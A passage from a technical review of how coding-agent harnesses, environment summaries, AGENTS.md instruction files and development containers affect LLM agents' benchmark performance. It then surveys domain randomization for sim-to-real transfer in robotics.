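Thangarajah and colleagues think much of the gap comes from planning. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase, OpenHands spreads planning through the run, and mini-swe-agent has no planning structure. If they are right, fine-tuning would teach a model patterns of work specific to one harness, such as how long to explore before editing, that would fit badly in another.

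The paper reaches this conclusion partly by elimination. All four harnesses run the same basic loop of acting and reading output, so a fine-tuned model should be able to work in any of them, and planning is the most visible remaining difference. However, tool formats, output handling and history also differ, and a format problem caused the biggest drop in the paper's table. The paper acknowledges that it did not isolate planning from these other differences.

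In the first experiment, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct solved 42.8% of tasks in Claude Code without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Good plans clearly help, but the 15-point gain doesn't show that models fail in new harnesses because they plan in the wrong style. A plan from a stronger model may already contain the diagnosis of the bug, and the planner had up to 500 turns to explore the repository, on top of the 100 turns for the repair.

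They then fine-tuned the same model on 576 successful runs by GLM-4.7 in Claude Code, each with a planning phase and an execution phase. Training only on the planning phases raised the model's score from 42.8% to 53.8%, even when it wrote no plan during the test. Thangarajah and colleagues infer that the model had learned Claude Code's general way of working. But practice with Claude Code's tools could explain the gain just as well, since the planning phases supplied about 25 training examples per run, many of them presumably calls to its tools for reading and searching.

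The next table compares the model before fine-tuning with the version trained on both phases, which is the main test of whether the skill transfers.

| Harness | No plan, before | No plan, after | Own plan, before | Own plan, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used in training) | 42.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | 47.4% | 49.4% |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 42.4% |

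The method was meant to close the gap in performance between harnesses. The model improved in all of them, but without a plan it gained 10.0 points in Claude Code, 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-swe-agent, so its score in Claude Code went from 7.4 to 13.6 points above its score in mini-swe-agent.

The paper measures its headline gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-swe-agent by comparing the new model with a plan to the old model without one, so part of each gain comes from adding the plan. The 1.6-point gain is only eight tasks out of 500, and Liu and Han cite a study in which ten reruns of one unchanged agent on this benchmark differed by up to 6 points. A fairer test would also fine-tune a model on ordinary runs without separate plans, but Thangarajah and colleagues leave that test for later work.

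### Studies that find small effects

DeepSeek tested one of its models in eight harness configurations, with the same weights and settings each time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the results on DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks, and on Terminal-Bench.

| Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal (bash only) | 72.6% | 90.6% |
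| DeepSeek Harness, Standard (26 tools) | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC (the model writes programs that call tools) | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

DeepSeek describes the model as robust, and it is compared with Nebius or SWE-Lego, but its failure rate on DeepSWE is still a third higher in OpenCode (34.5%) than in mini-swe-agent (25.8%). Chance is less of a concern here than in most comparisons, because each DeepSWE score averages eight attempts per task. Four releases of Claude Code differed by only 1.4 points, so ordinary updates to a harness seem to matter less than switching to another one.

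DeepSeek says the result is consistent with the variety of tools and formats in the model's training data. This is plausible, but DeepSeek doesn't compare the model with one trained on a narrower range.

Dan and colleagues report an even smaller effect from their test of three open-weight models in three harnesses. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs of the same task.

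The 0.3% sounds more decisive than it is, because nearly every run succeeded. With an average pass rate of 94%, a pass-or-fail result has a variance of $0.94 \times 0.06$. Suppose one harness passed 97% of tasks and another 91%, each 3 points from the average. The harness would then explain only

$$\frac{0.03^2}{0.94 \times 0.06} \approx 1.6\%$$

of the variance, even though the weaker harness failed three times as often. An average over models can also hide a problem with one of them, in this case Inkling, whose scores varied much more than those of the other two. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in Pi.

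Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and with so few tasks even the 8-point gap could be chance. They also gave all three harnesses largely the same system prompt, which normally changes with the harness.

Token use differed far more. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. OpenCode also had about ten times as many turns in which the agent neither changed a file nor ran a new command.

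The 40-fold figure may overstate the real gap. Goose's total works out at about 750 tokens per turn, which looks too low for an agent that normally resends its instructions and history each turn, and Vats and Golev list differences in token counting among the likely causes of the gap. Dan and colleagues found a smaller difference. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent as in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every harness they tested.

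None of these comparisons shows how much the results would change if the same harness ran again. Liu and Han tested this by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode, and repeating at least some of the runs for every model. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

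Two differences stood out. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set, apparently because OpenCode didn't continue replies that hit the output limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-swe-agent on the hard tasks, but almost 9 points lower in OpenCode in DeepSeek's own test on DeepSWE. The better harness can evidently depend on the tasks as well as the model, so a general ranking of harnesses is rather pointless.

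### Why the estimates differ so much

Model size alone can't explain gaps of 29 or 44 points between harnesses. The four fine-tuned models in the DCAS study have 30 to 32 billion parameters, but Liu and Han tested models of similar size, with 27 and 35 billion, whose scores on the larger task set differed by at most about 9 points between harnesses. General ability may matter more, because a capable model can read an error and change its format. But even for a strong model like Claude Sonnet 5, changing only the harness more than doubled the score on OS-Bench's Linux tasks.

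Training breadth probably explains more of the difference. SWE-Lego and Nebius trained on runs from a single harness, while large developers can draw on many. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training data from six harnesses, including OpenHands, SWE-agent and Claude Code. It also reports that training on one harness transferred weakly to others. Models trained on OpenHands runs did poorly in SWE-agent, but transfer in the other direction was moderately successful.

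Nex-N1 is the main evidence against this explanation, because it was trained on a mix of formats but scored low with mini-swe-agent. That score would still fit the explanation if the mix contained nothing like mini-swe-agent's single bash tool, but breadth would then help only with harnesses that resemble those in training. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning across varied harnesses makes scores less sensitive to the harness, although scores in *Harness-S* (2026) still drop outside the training harness.

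Thangarajah and colleagues used version 0.0.55 of the OpenCode harness, while Dan and colleagues, DeepSeek, and Liu and Han used version 1.18. The low OpenCode scores in the DCAS study may therefore be weak evidence of how the current program performs.

The connections between a model, a harness and a benchmark can also be faulty. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In the DCAS study, the researchers left out Codex because it stopped responding after 10 to 18 exchanges through the translation program. A less obvious fault could lower a score unnoticed.

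Counting the replies that a harness couldn't parse takes almost no effort and would catch the clearest of these problems. If most runs contain no valid tool call, as with SWE-Lego in OpenCode, a small program that converts the model's format into the harness's may recover more of the lost score than further training. If the calls are valid but the score is still low, the cause is more likely to be the model's working habits or something missing from the new harness.

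## Telling the agent about the machine, or fixing the machine

Most people who use coding agents can't retrain the model, but they can give it facts about the machine, make the machine more like a training container, or change the harness. Giving it facts takes the least effort, and there is some evidence that it helps. When Singh and colleagues told agents what had changed in a task, the agents regained most of the success they had lost.

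### A summary of the machine in the prompt

A harness can run one command before the model's first turn and put the output in the prompt. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent searched for a better harness for Terminal-Bench 2, which has 89 shell tasks. The search started from existing harnesses, including Terminus-KIRA, and the main change it found was to add such a command. The output lists the working directory, up to 20 entries from the task's folder, the available memory, and the versions of languages and package managers. If the command fails or takes more than 15 seconds, the agent starts without this information.

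Lee and colleagues estimate that the summary saves the 2 to 4 turns that agents typically spend finding these facts. Its effect on the pass rate is less clear. With Claude Opus 4.6, the new harness passed 76.4% of tasks and Terminus-KIRA passed 74.7%, a difference of one or two tasks. The researchers also searched for the harness on the same tasks they used to measure it, which tends to inflate the result.

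The biggest gains came on tasks that need specialised software, such as chess engines or bioinformatics libraries. The summary doesn't list these tools, so it probably helped by showing how the agent could install them, or by leaving more turns for the work.

When the harness provides a summary, $c$ in the earlier inequality falls to almost nothing because the agent spends no step on the check. The check is then worth having even if the assumption is rarely false.

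A list of installed programs leaves out the machine's rules, which can be harder to discover. *OR-License* (2026), a benchmark of business planning tasks, tells the agent in its prompt that every command runs in a new shell, that the input folder is read-only and that there is no outside network. Because each command runs in a new shell, a Python environment stays active only for the command that activates it.

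### Start-up checks for an unknown machine

If the harness provides no summary, the agent can collect the facts itself. It first has to know which shell it is using, and this line gives a useful answer in all the common ones:

```
echo "bash=$BASH_VERSION zsh=$ZSH_VERSION home=$HOME"
```

bash and zsh each fill in their own version number. PowerShell leaves both blank and prints a home folder such as `C:\Users\ana`, while cmd.exe prints the variable names unchanged. The agent can then choose the right column of this table.

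| bash or zsh | PowerShell | Assumption it tests |
|---|---|---|
| `uname -sm` | `$PSVersionTable` | The shell and its tools behave as they do on Linux |
| `whoami` | Same | The agent is root and can install system packages |
| `git rev-parse --show-toplevel` | Same | The repository is at the expected path |
| `git status --short` | Same | Nobody has left unfinished edits |
| `ls -a` | `ls -Force` | The project has no environment or lock file of its own |
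| `type -a python python3` | `where.exe python python3` | There is only one Python on the machine |
| `.venv/bin/python --version`, if `.venv` exists | `.venv\Scripts\python --version` | The project uses the machine's default version |
| `git ls-files .github Makefile tox.ini`, then read what it lists | Same | Plain `pytest` is the right test command |
| `-m pip index versions pytest`, after the path of the project's Python | Same | pip can reach a package registry |
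| The project's own test command | Same | The tests run and pass before the first edit |

The agent can combine the first six rows into a single command. The network check can wait until the task needs a new package.

The whole routine takes about four or five turns, which is a lot for a one-line fix. Nobody has measured how much this list helps, and Engländer and colleagues found that agents can overlook a fact even after printing it.

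### Instruction files

Developers can also write facts down once, in a file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` at the top of the repository. The harness adds the file to the prompt at the start of every session. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories that found agent instructions in 26.3% of them. Build and test commands are among the most common contents.

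In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They built CTXBench, a set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written such a file. Four agents attempted each task once with no file, once with a file the agent's own model had generated, and once with the developers' file.

| Agent | Solved, no file | Solved, generated file | Solved, developers' file | Cost per task, no file | Cost per task, developers' file |
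|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | $1.15 | $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | $0.38 | $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | $0.18 | $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | $0.13 | $0.15 |

On average, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 points and the generated ones lowered it by about 2. Either change could be due to chance, but the gap of about 4 points between them is less likely to be ($p = 0.038$). Costs rose by an average of 19% with the developers' files and 23% with the generated ones. On 300 SWE-bench tasks, generated files again left success almost unchanged and raised costs by 20%.

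The agents read the instructions. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and under 0.05. A single line can evidently get an agent to switch from its usual tool, which is what a developer with an unusual setup needs.

Facts about a machine may still help agents, despite the small effect on success. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared each environment before the agent started, which left little for installation instructions to fix. The repositories also had other documentation. When the researchers deleted it for three of the agents, the generated files raised success by 2.7% on average. A stronger test of whether facts about a machine help would leave the environment unprepared and compare agents with and without a file that explains it.

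Much of the extra cost came from agents following the files' instructions, which led them to run more tests and read more files. When the researchers removed the testing instructions from GPT-5.2's generated files, the average cost on CTXBench fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, got a more favourable result on efficiency. They ran Codex on 124 small changes from 10 repositories, and the median time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds when the file was present. Median output tokens fell by 17%, but median total tokens hardly changed. They didn't check whether the code was correct, so some of the faster runs may have produced worse code. The two studies used different tasks and measured cost differently, and I don't expect a file to save money in general.

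### When the instructions go out of date

An instruction file can create the false assumptions it was meant to prevent. The analysis framework pyflow moved some tests from `tests/ifds` to `tests/analysis/ifds` in July 2026, but its `AGENTS.md` still listed the old path. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) uses this line and two other real ones to compare stale, corrected and deleted instructions over 732 runs.

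Agents used the stale test path in 78 of 80 runs. pytest found no tests there, but agents often piped its output through `tail`, so the shell reported success. In 19 of the 40 runs by Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check of the fix ran no tests. The agents recovered and fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a success rate alone would have hidden the problem. Sonnet needed about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected line, an increase of a third.

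Deleting the line didn't save Sonnet any calls, because it then had to work out how to run the tests. None of the agents repaired the file, so the next session would start with the same mistake. Mehtiyev and colleagues detected no extra effort from the other two stale instructions, one of which agents never followed because their tasks didn't require it.

Stale instructions can do more damage when they concern the code itself. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 projects where the instruction file specified one convention and the code used another. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

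Xu and Wu think this happens because the file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to rank lower. Adding a sentence that gave the code precedence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. If they are right, an outdated Python version listed in `AGENTS.md` could also outweigh the output of `python --version`. A similar sentence putting command output first might prevent this, but their experiment didn't include facts about the machine.

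These results suggest keeping different facts in different places. A test command is the same for everyone on the project, so it belongs in the repository's instruction file. The location of Python differs between colleagues' laptops, so it fits better in a summary that the harness creates at each start. Codex and Claude Code also read a personal instruction file from the user's home folder, which suits facts that rarely change, such as a company proxy.

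### Development containers, WSL2 and setup files

A developer can instead give the agent a machine that already matches its assumptions. A development container is one that the project describes in a file, so that an editor can build the same environment for everyone. For the invoice program, the file `.devcontainer/devcontainer.json` could be:

```
{
  "image": "mcr.microsoft.com/devcontainers/python:3.9",
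  "postCreateCommand": "pip install -e . pytest"
}
```

Here `python` runs Python 3.9, as it does on the company's server. The agent's first attempt to parse the date would crash as the issue describes, and the agent would not have access to the misleading Python 3.12. Prepared images also helped RepoLaunch build more projects than it could from a bare system.

On Windows, WSL2 gives the agent bash and the GNU tools, but OpenAI recommends Codex's native Windows mode by default. Its guide suggests WSL2 for projects that need Linux tools, for developers who already work in WSL2, and for machines where neither version of the Windows sandbox works. OpenAI also advises keeping the repository in the Linux home folder, because work under `/mnt/c`, where WSL2 mounts the Windows drive, can be slow and cause permission problems. WSL2 also normally adds Windows folders to `PATH`, so `npm` may run the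 Windows copy.

Cloud agents start on a fresh machine for every task, and the project can prepare it. GitHub's Copilot agent runs the steps in a file named `copilot-setup-steps.yml` before the model starts. GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* explains that without these steps, the agent can find and install dependencies by trial and error, but this is slow and unreliable, and the agent may have no access to private packages.

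The steps run on Ubuntu by default. Since February 2026, a project can select Windows by changing the `runs-on` setting, as GitHub's *Use Copilot coding agent with Windows projects* explains. Copilot's built-in firewall doesn't work on Windows, so GitHub recommends Windows only where the customer can control the network another way. Copilot's agent doesn't support macOS.

A setup file has an advantage over written instructions because GitHub runs it whenever someone changes it, and a broken step produces an error. But if a step fails when the agent is about to start, GitHub skips the remaining steps and lets the agent begin on a half-prepared machine, perhaps one with Node.js but none of the project's packages. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced that the setup steps would appear in the session log, so developers can see there what happened.

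Some tasks need the real machine. A Linux container can't build an iPhone app, test a Windows installer, or reproduce a fault in one laptop's graphics driver. Moving a Windows project into WSL2 may hide a Windows bug, since the tests then run on Linux. The container also can't access the developer's own database and saved logins unless someone connects them, which reduces its isolation.

### A more convenient workspace

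A workspace can also be easier to use without being more familiar. In *ENVOPT* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), one agent reorganised the files and tools that a second agent worked with, while the second agent's model and harness stayed the same. The first agent watched the second attempt practice tasks, changed the workspace, and kept changes that lowered the cost without seeming to reduce accuracy.

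Two of the five tests used software repositories. For Bleve, a search library, the first agent wrote a program that reads a bug report and lists the eight files most likely to need changes. The working agent stayed close to a perfect score and took 56.9% of the time it needed with a rival method that writes instructions. For Tenacity, a Python library, the first agent added a script that finds and runs the tests relevant to an edit. The pass rate was 8.9% higher than with a second rival method that trains a separate model to give advice.

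Across all five tests, costs fell by 48% on average, with similar or better success. This is good evidence that the workspace matters even when the model and harness stay fixed, but only indirect evidence about environment assumptions. Li, Mao and colleagues changed how information was arranged, not the operating system, the project's path or the shell.

The added tools can also introduce new faults. One check for Bleve worked on its practice tasks, then rejected correct fixes in the next group of tasks. In a data-engineering workspace, a new tool split database queries at every semicolon, including those inside quoted text. The bug survived several rounds of changes because the working agent blamed its own code for the failures and rebuilt that code instead.

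### Native shells and clearer errors

The harness can remove some problems without changing the machine. Win-agent, for example, gives the model PowerShell instead of bash. According to Jin and colleagues, it also supports Linux containers, so researchers could use one harness to compare Windows and Linux.

Some failures need only a better error message. In one session that Tang and colleagues describe, a developer asked an agent to deploy a program, and the agent joined two commands with `&&` in a version of PowerShell that rejects it. The developer passed on the error, and the agent then ran the commands separately. Evidently it could adapt its commands once it had identified the shell. A harness could add the shell's name and version to every syntax error, which would use a few extra tokens only when an error occurs.

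The harness can partly fix the silent failure in pyflow, too, by starting bash with `set -o pipefail`. A pipeline then reports an error when any program in it fails, so `tail` no longer hides pytest's exit status. But some harmless pipelines will also look like failures, for example when `head` stops reading before the first program has finished writing.

Harnesses that shorten old output can show where they removed text. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the harness replaces a removed result with a note that includes the result's length and an instruction for the model to read the file or run the command again. This note makes an agent less likely to mistake missing text for an empty result. None of these studies measures how much clearer messages alone improve success.

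### When a paragraph of facts is enough

If one paragraph in the prompt removes a failure, retraining the model to avoid that failure may be a waste of money. A developer can write the paragraph in minutes, check it and change it when the machine changes. The experiment with Qwen3-8B also suggests that information in the prompt can help, since the model adapted its checking to the penalties only when its prompt contained the relevant probabilities. So it makes sense to try the paragraph first and consider training only for failures that remain.

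Some failures clearly remain even when the agent is told about the machine. The prompt in OS-Bench named PowerShell, yet even the best model failed most of the Windows tasks. Those tasks are hard for other reasons too, but knowing the name of the system evidently wasn't enough. The agents that Singh and colleagues tested didn't regain all of their lost success either.

The bigger weakness is that someone has to know which facts to include. By default, macOS treats `sample.json` and `Sample.json` as the same file, while Linux treats them as two. A development container on a Mac usually opens the project folder from the Mac's disk, so file names in that folder follow the Mac's rule even though every command in the start-up routine reports Linux. An agent can write a test that opens `Sample.json` when the file is named `sample.json`, and the test will pass in the container and fail in CI.

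## Domain randomization in robotics

Robotics researchers often train a robot's policy in a simulator because practice on real hardware is slow and can damage it. But they don't know the real robot's exact friction or motor delay, and a policy trained with one set of values can depend on them and fail on the real robot. Domain randomization trains the policy in many versions of the simulator with randomly chosen values. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has since applied this method to language models that call tools.

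### The objective

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, train a policy to maximize its average reward over many versions of the simulator:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho_\mu}\big[J(\pi, \mu)\big], \qquad J(\pi, \mu) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_0, a_0) + \dots + r(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}) \;\big|\; \pi, \mu\,\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is a list of simulator parameters, such as masses and friction, and training draws them from the distribution $\rho_\mu$. The policy $\pi$ chooses an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and receives the reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. $J(\pi, \mu)$ is the policy's average total reward over an episode of $T$ steps in one version of the simulator, and training maximizes the average of $J$ over all versions.

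In ordinary training, $\mu$ never changes, so the assumption is never false. This corresponds to $q = 0$ in the earlier inequality for environment checks. Randomization makes $q$ positive, but only for the parameters that the designer includes in $\mu$. The formula also maximizes an average, so a policy can score well while failing in a rare version of the simulator.

### Random images

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on crude simulated images to locate an object on a table from one camera image. They gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checker pattern, and varied the lights, the camera position and the number of distracting objects (0 to 10).

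On 480 real photographs, the average error was within 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot using two of the most reliable detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Most of the networks started from weights trained on real photographs, but with enough simulated images, random starting weights worked nearly as well.

The researchers then removed one kind of variation at a time. Training without distracting objects raised the error in cluttered scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, but tests on photographs of a single object would not have revealed this weakness, because the error there hardly changed (1.5 cm instead of 1.3 cm). Keeping the camera still in training raised the single-object error to 2.0 cm, while leaving out random image noise made almost no difference. Accuracy also fell markedly when the 10,000 training images used fewer than 1,000 different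 textures.

### Random physics

Peng and colleagues applied domain randomization to movement, varying 95 parameters for a robot arm that had to push a puck to a target. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value, and joint damping from a fifth to twenty times. Most values stayed fixed within an episode, but sensor noise and the time between actions varied from step to step.

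They compared four policies, one of them with an LSTM, a kind of neural network that has a memory of earlier steps.

| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the real robot | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, trained without randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| No memory, randomized | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Sees its last 8 states and actions, randomized | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| LSTM memory, randomized | 91% | 89% | 28 |

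Randomization clearly mattered, since the policy trained without it never succeeded on the real robot. The evidence that memory helped is weaker. The LSTM succeeded in 25 of 28 real trials and the policy with a short history succeeded in 14 of 20, a difference that chance could explain.

Fixing one parameter at a time showed which variations the LSTM policy needed. Its real-world success rate fell from 89% to 64% with fixed masses for the arm's parts and to 48% with fixed puck friction. It fell furthest with a fixed time between actions, to 29%, and without sensor noise, to 25%. A designer who thought only about the mechanics of pushing could easily have left out variable timing and sensor noise.

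### Tolerating or identifying the environment

A policy can cope with random parameters either by using one behaviour that is tolerable for all of them or by inferring the current values from its observations and adapting. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, makes the same distinction.

In a made-up example, a robot faces a smooth or a rough table with equal probability and pushes an object $H$ times. A gentle push scores 1 on the smooth table and 0 on the rough one, a hard push does the reverse, and a medium push scores 0.6 on both. Without memory or a view of the surface, the best policy is to always push with medium force, which scores $0.6H$. With memory, the robot can try a gentle push and use the result to choose the right force for the rest. It scores 0.5 on average for the first push and 1 for each later one, or $H - 0.5$ in total. Over ten pushes, that is 9.5 instead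 of 6.

The first push works as an environment check. A robot trained only on the smooth table would always push gently and score 0 on the rough one.

Identifying a parameter helps only if its value lasts long enough to use. The detector that Tobin and colleagues trained sees a single image, so it can only learn to tolerate variation. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested robot policies that turn images and instructions into movements. Changing the background or camera position in every frame, instead of once per episode, raised real-world success by roughly 3–8%. A policy gains little from remembering a camera position that changes every frame, so the improvement suggests that tolerating this kind of variation matters more than identifying it.

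### Automatic domain randomization

Someone still has to choose the randomization ranges. This takes careful tuning and human effort, which *Point Bridge* (2026) lists among the method's main drawbacks. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice for OpenAI's robot hand.

Their algorithm, automatic domain randomization, draws each parameter $\mu_i$ uniformly from a range $[\phi_i^L, \phi_i^H]$. For the hand's policy, both ends start at a calibrated value, so there is no variation at first. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

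1. Draw a value for every parameter from its current range.
2. Pick one parameter at random, and pick its lower or upper end with equal probability. Set the parameter to exactly that end.
3. Run the policy in this simulator and add its score to a list kept for that end.
4. Once the list has $m$ scores, average them and clear the list. If the average is at least $t_H$, move the end outwards by $\Delta$, which widens the range. If it is at most $t_L$, move the end inwards by $\Delta$. Otherwise, leave it where it is.

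These tests make up a fraction $p_b$ of all runs. The other runs draw every parameter from its range and only provide training data.

For example, suppose friction ranges from 0.8 to 1.2, with $\Delta = 0.1$, $t_L = 10$ and $t_H = 20$. If the policy averages 24 successes at a friction of 1.2, the range becomes 0.8 to 1.3. If it later averages 7 successes at a friction of 0.8, the range shrinks to 0.9 to 1.3. Testing at the ends can reveal poor performance that an average over the whole range could hide.

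Akkaya and colleagues measured the overall width of the ranges as

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. An increase of 0.69 means that the ranges are twice as wide on average. The next table shows how many times in a row the hand turned a block to a requested orientation, up to a maximum of 50. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

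| Ranges | Training time | Width | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 13.8 days | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | Longer, with more computing power | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
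| Automatic, XXL | Longer, with more computing power | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the policies trained with the hand-chosen and large automatic ranges, which had the same training time and settings. They did about equally well in simulation, but the automatic one achieved five times as many successes on the real hand. The other rows are harder to interpret because the policies with wider ranges also trained for longer.

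Widening the ranges gradually also sped up learning. When the researchers trained new policies with wide ranges from the start, wider ranges made learning slower. They measured this only in simulation.

The benefit of randomization was clearest in the network that located the Rubik's cube from camera images. Randomization raised the error in the cube's orientation from 4° to 7° in simulation but cut it from 129° to 8° on real images.

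Ordinary software worked out the moves to solve the cube, and the robot hand carried them out. OpenAI reported that the hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 rotations to undo, and in 20% when it took 26, the hardest case. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the hand could also cope with disturbances absent from training, such as a prod from a stuffed giraffe. Training took several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

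Akkaya and colleagues report signs that the policy, which had an LSTM, adapted to the real hand as it worked. According to Packt Hub, the hand was much more likely to fail during the first few rotations. The policy may still have been identifying the hand's properties then, but early failures alone don't prove it.

### What the theory requires

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, asked when a randomized policy should work in reality. They treat the simulator as a set of possible worlds and assume that the real world, $\mathcal{M}^*$, is one of them. The loss from training in simulation is

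$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^*_{\mathcal{M}^*} - V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$$

where $V^*_{\mathcal{M}^*}$ is the expected total reward of the best policy for the real world over $H$ steps, and $V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$ is that of policy $\pi$. If the gap grows in proportion to $H$, the policy never stops losing reward. If it grows more slowly, the loss per step shrinks towards zero.

Suppose training chooses among $N$ worlds with equal probability, and some policy with memory loses at most $C$ in each of them. The randomized policy has the highest average reward, so its average loss is also at most $C$. Its loss in any one world can't be negative. Even if all of its losses fell on the real world, they would therefore add up to no more than $NC$:

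$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{DR}) \leq NC$$

How small $C$ can be depends on how easily the agent can tell the worlds apart. If the worlds in every pair respond noticeably differently to at least one action, the agent can use such actions to identify its world, and the gap grows only with a power of $\log H$. If some worlds are nearly identical, the gap grows roughly with $\sqrt{H}$, and no policy can avoid that rate in the worst case. Without memory, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, as it does for the robot that always pushes with medium force.

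The agent must also be able to reach any state from any other in a limited average time, which rules out irreversible mistakes. A robot hand that drops its cube breaks this condition, so the guarantee doesn't fully cover the cube task.

When the parameters vary continuously, there are infinitely many possible worlds, so Chen and colleagues replace $N$ with $1/\nu$, where $\nu$ is the probability that training draws a world close to the real one. They also assume that the policy's reward changes smoothly between nearby worlds, which adds a small term to the bound. If only 1% of the simulated worlds are close to the real one, the main term is $100C$. Adding implausible values to a parameter's range lowers $\nu$ and weakens the guarantee, but the bound is an upper limit and the actual loss may be much smaller.

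The analysis also assumes that training finds the best possible randomized policy. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) points out that the known bounds also need a finite set of actions, while most robots use continuous controls.

### Costs and current practice

Randomization ranges that are too wide can make a policy overcautious, because it avoids fast or precise movements that would fail in some versions of the simulator. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025), a walking robot's error in forward speed was 0.20 m/s with moderate ranges and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. Narrow ranges did worst, at 0.35 m/s.

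*GzDRL* (2026) tested domain randomization on a simulated drone balancing a pendulum. Varying its mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10% lowered the average reward during training from 428 to 398. But in 1,000 test episodes with varied dynamics, the randomized policy averaged 643, compared with 440 for the policy trained without randomization.

No randomization range covers an effect that the simulator leaves out. Akkaya and colleagues tried to account for such effects by adding disturbances from random neural networks. A policy from their earlier work had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand but averaged only 4.0 when they retested it, presumably because the hardware and simulation had changed. *SPiDR* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which every simulator can be arbitrarily close to reality and the policy trained with domain randomization still breaks a safety limit in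 the real environment.

*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) claims that domain randomization has fallen out of practice because too much of it makes policies conservative, and that teams now prefer to measure the robot and its state more carefully. That claim seems too strong, because recent work on humanoid robots still uses domain randomization. *CrossBFM* (2026) randomizes friction, delays, motor strength and other properties, but it varies motor strength by only 20% in either direction, whereas Peng and colleagues varied the corresponding settings from half to double.

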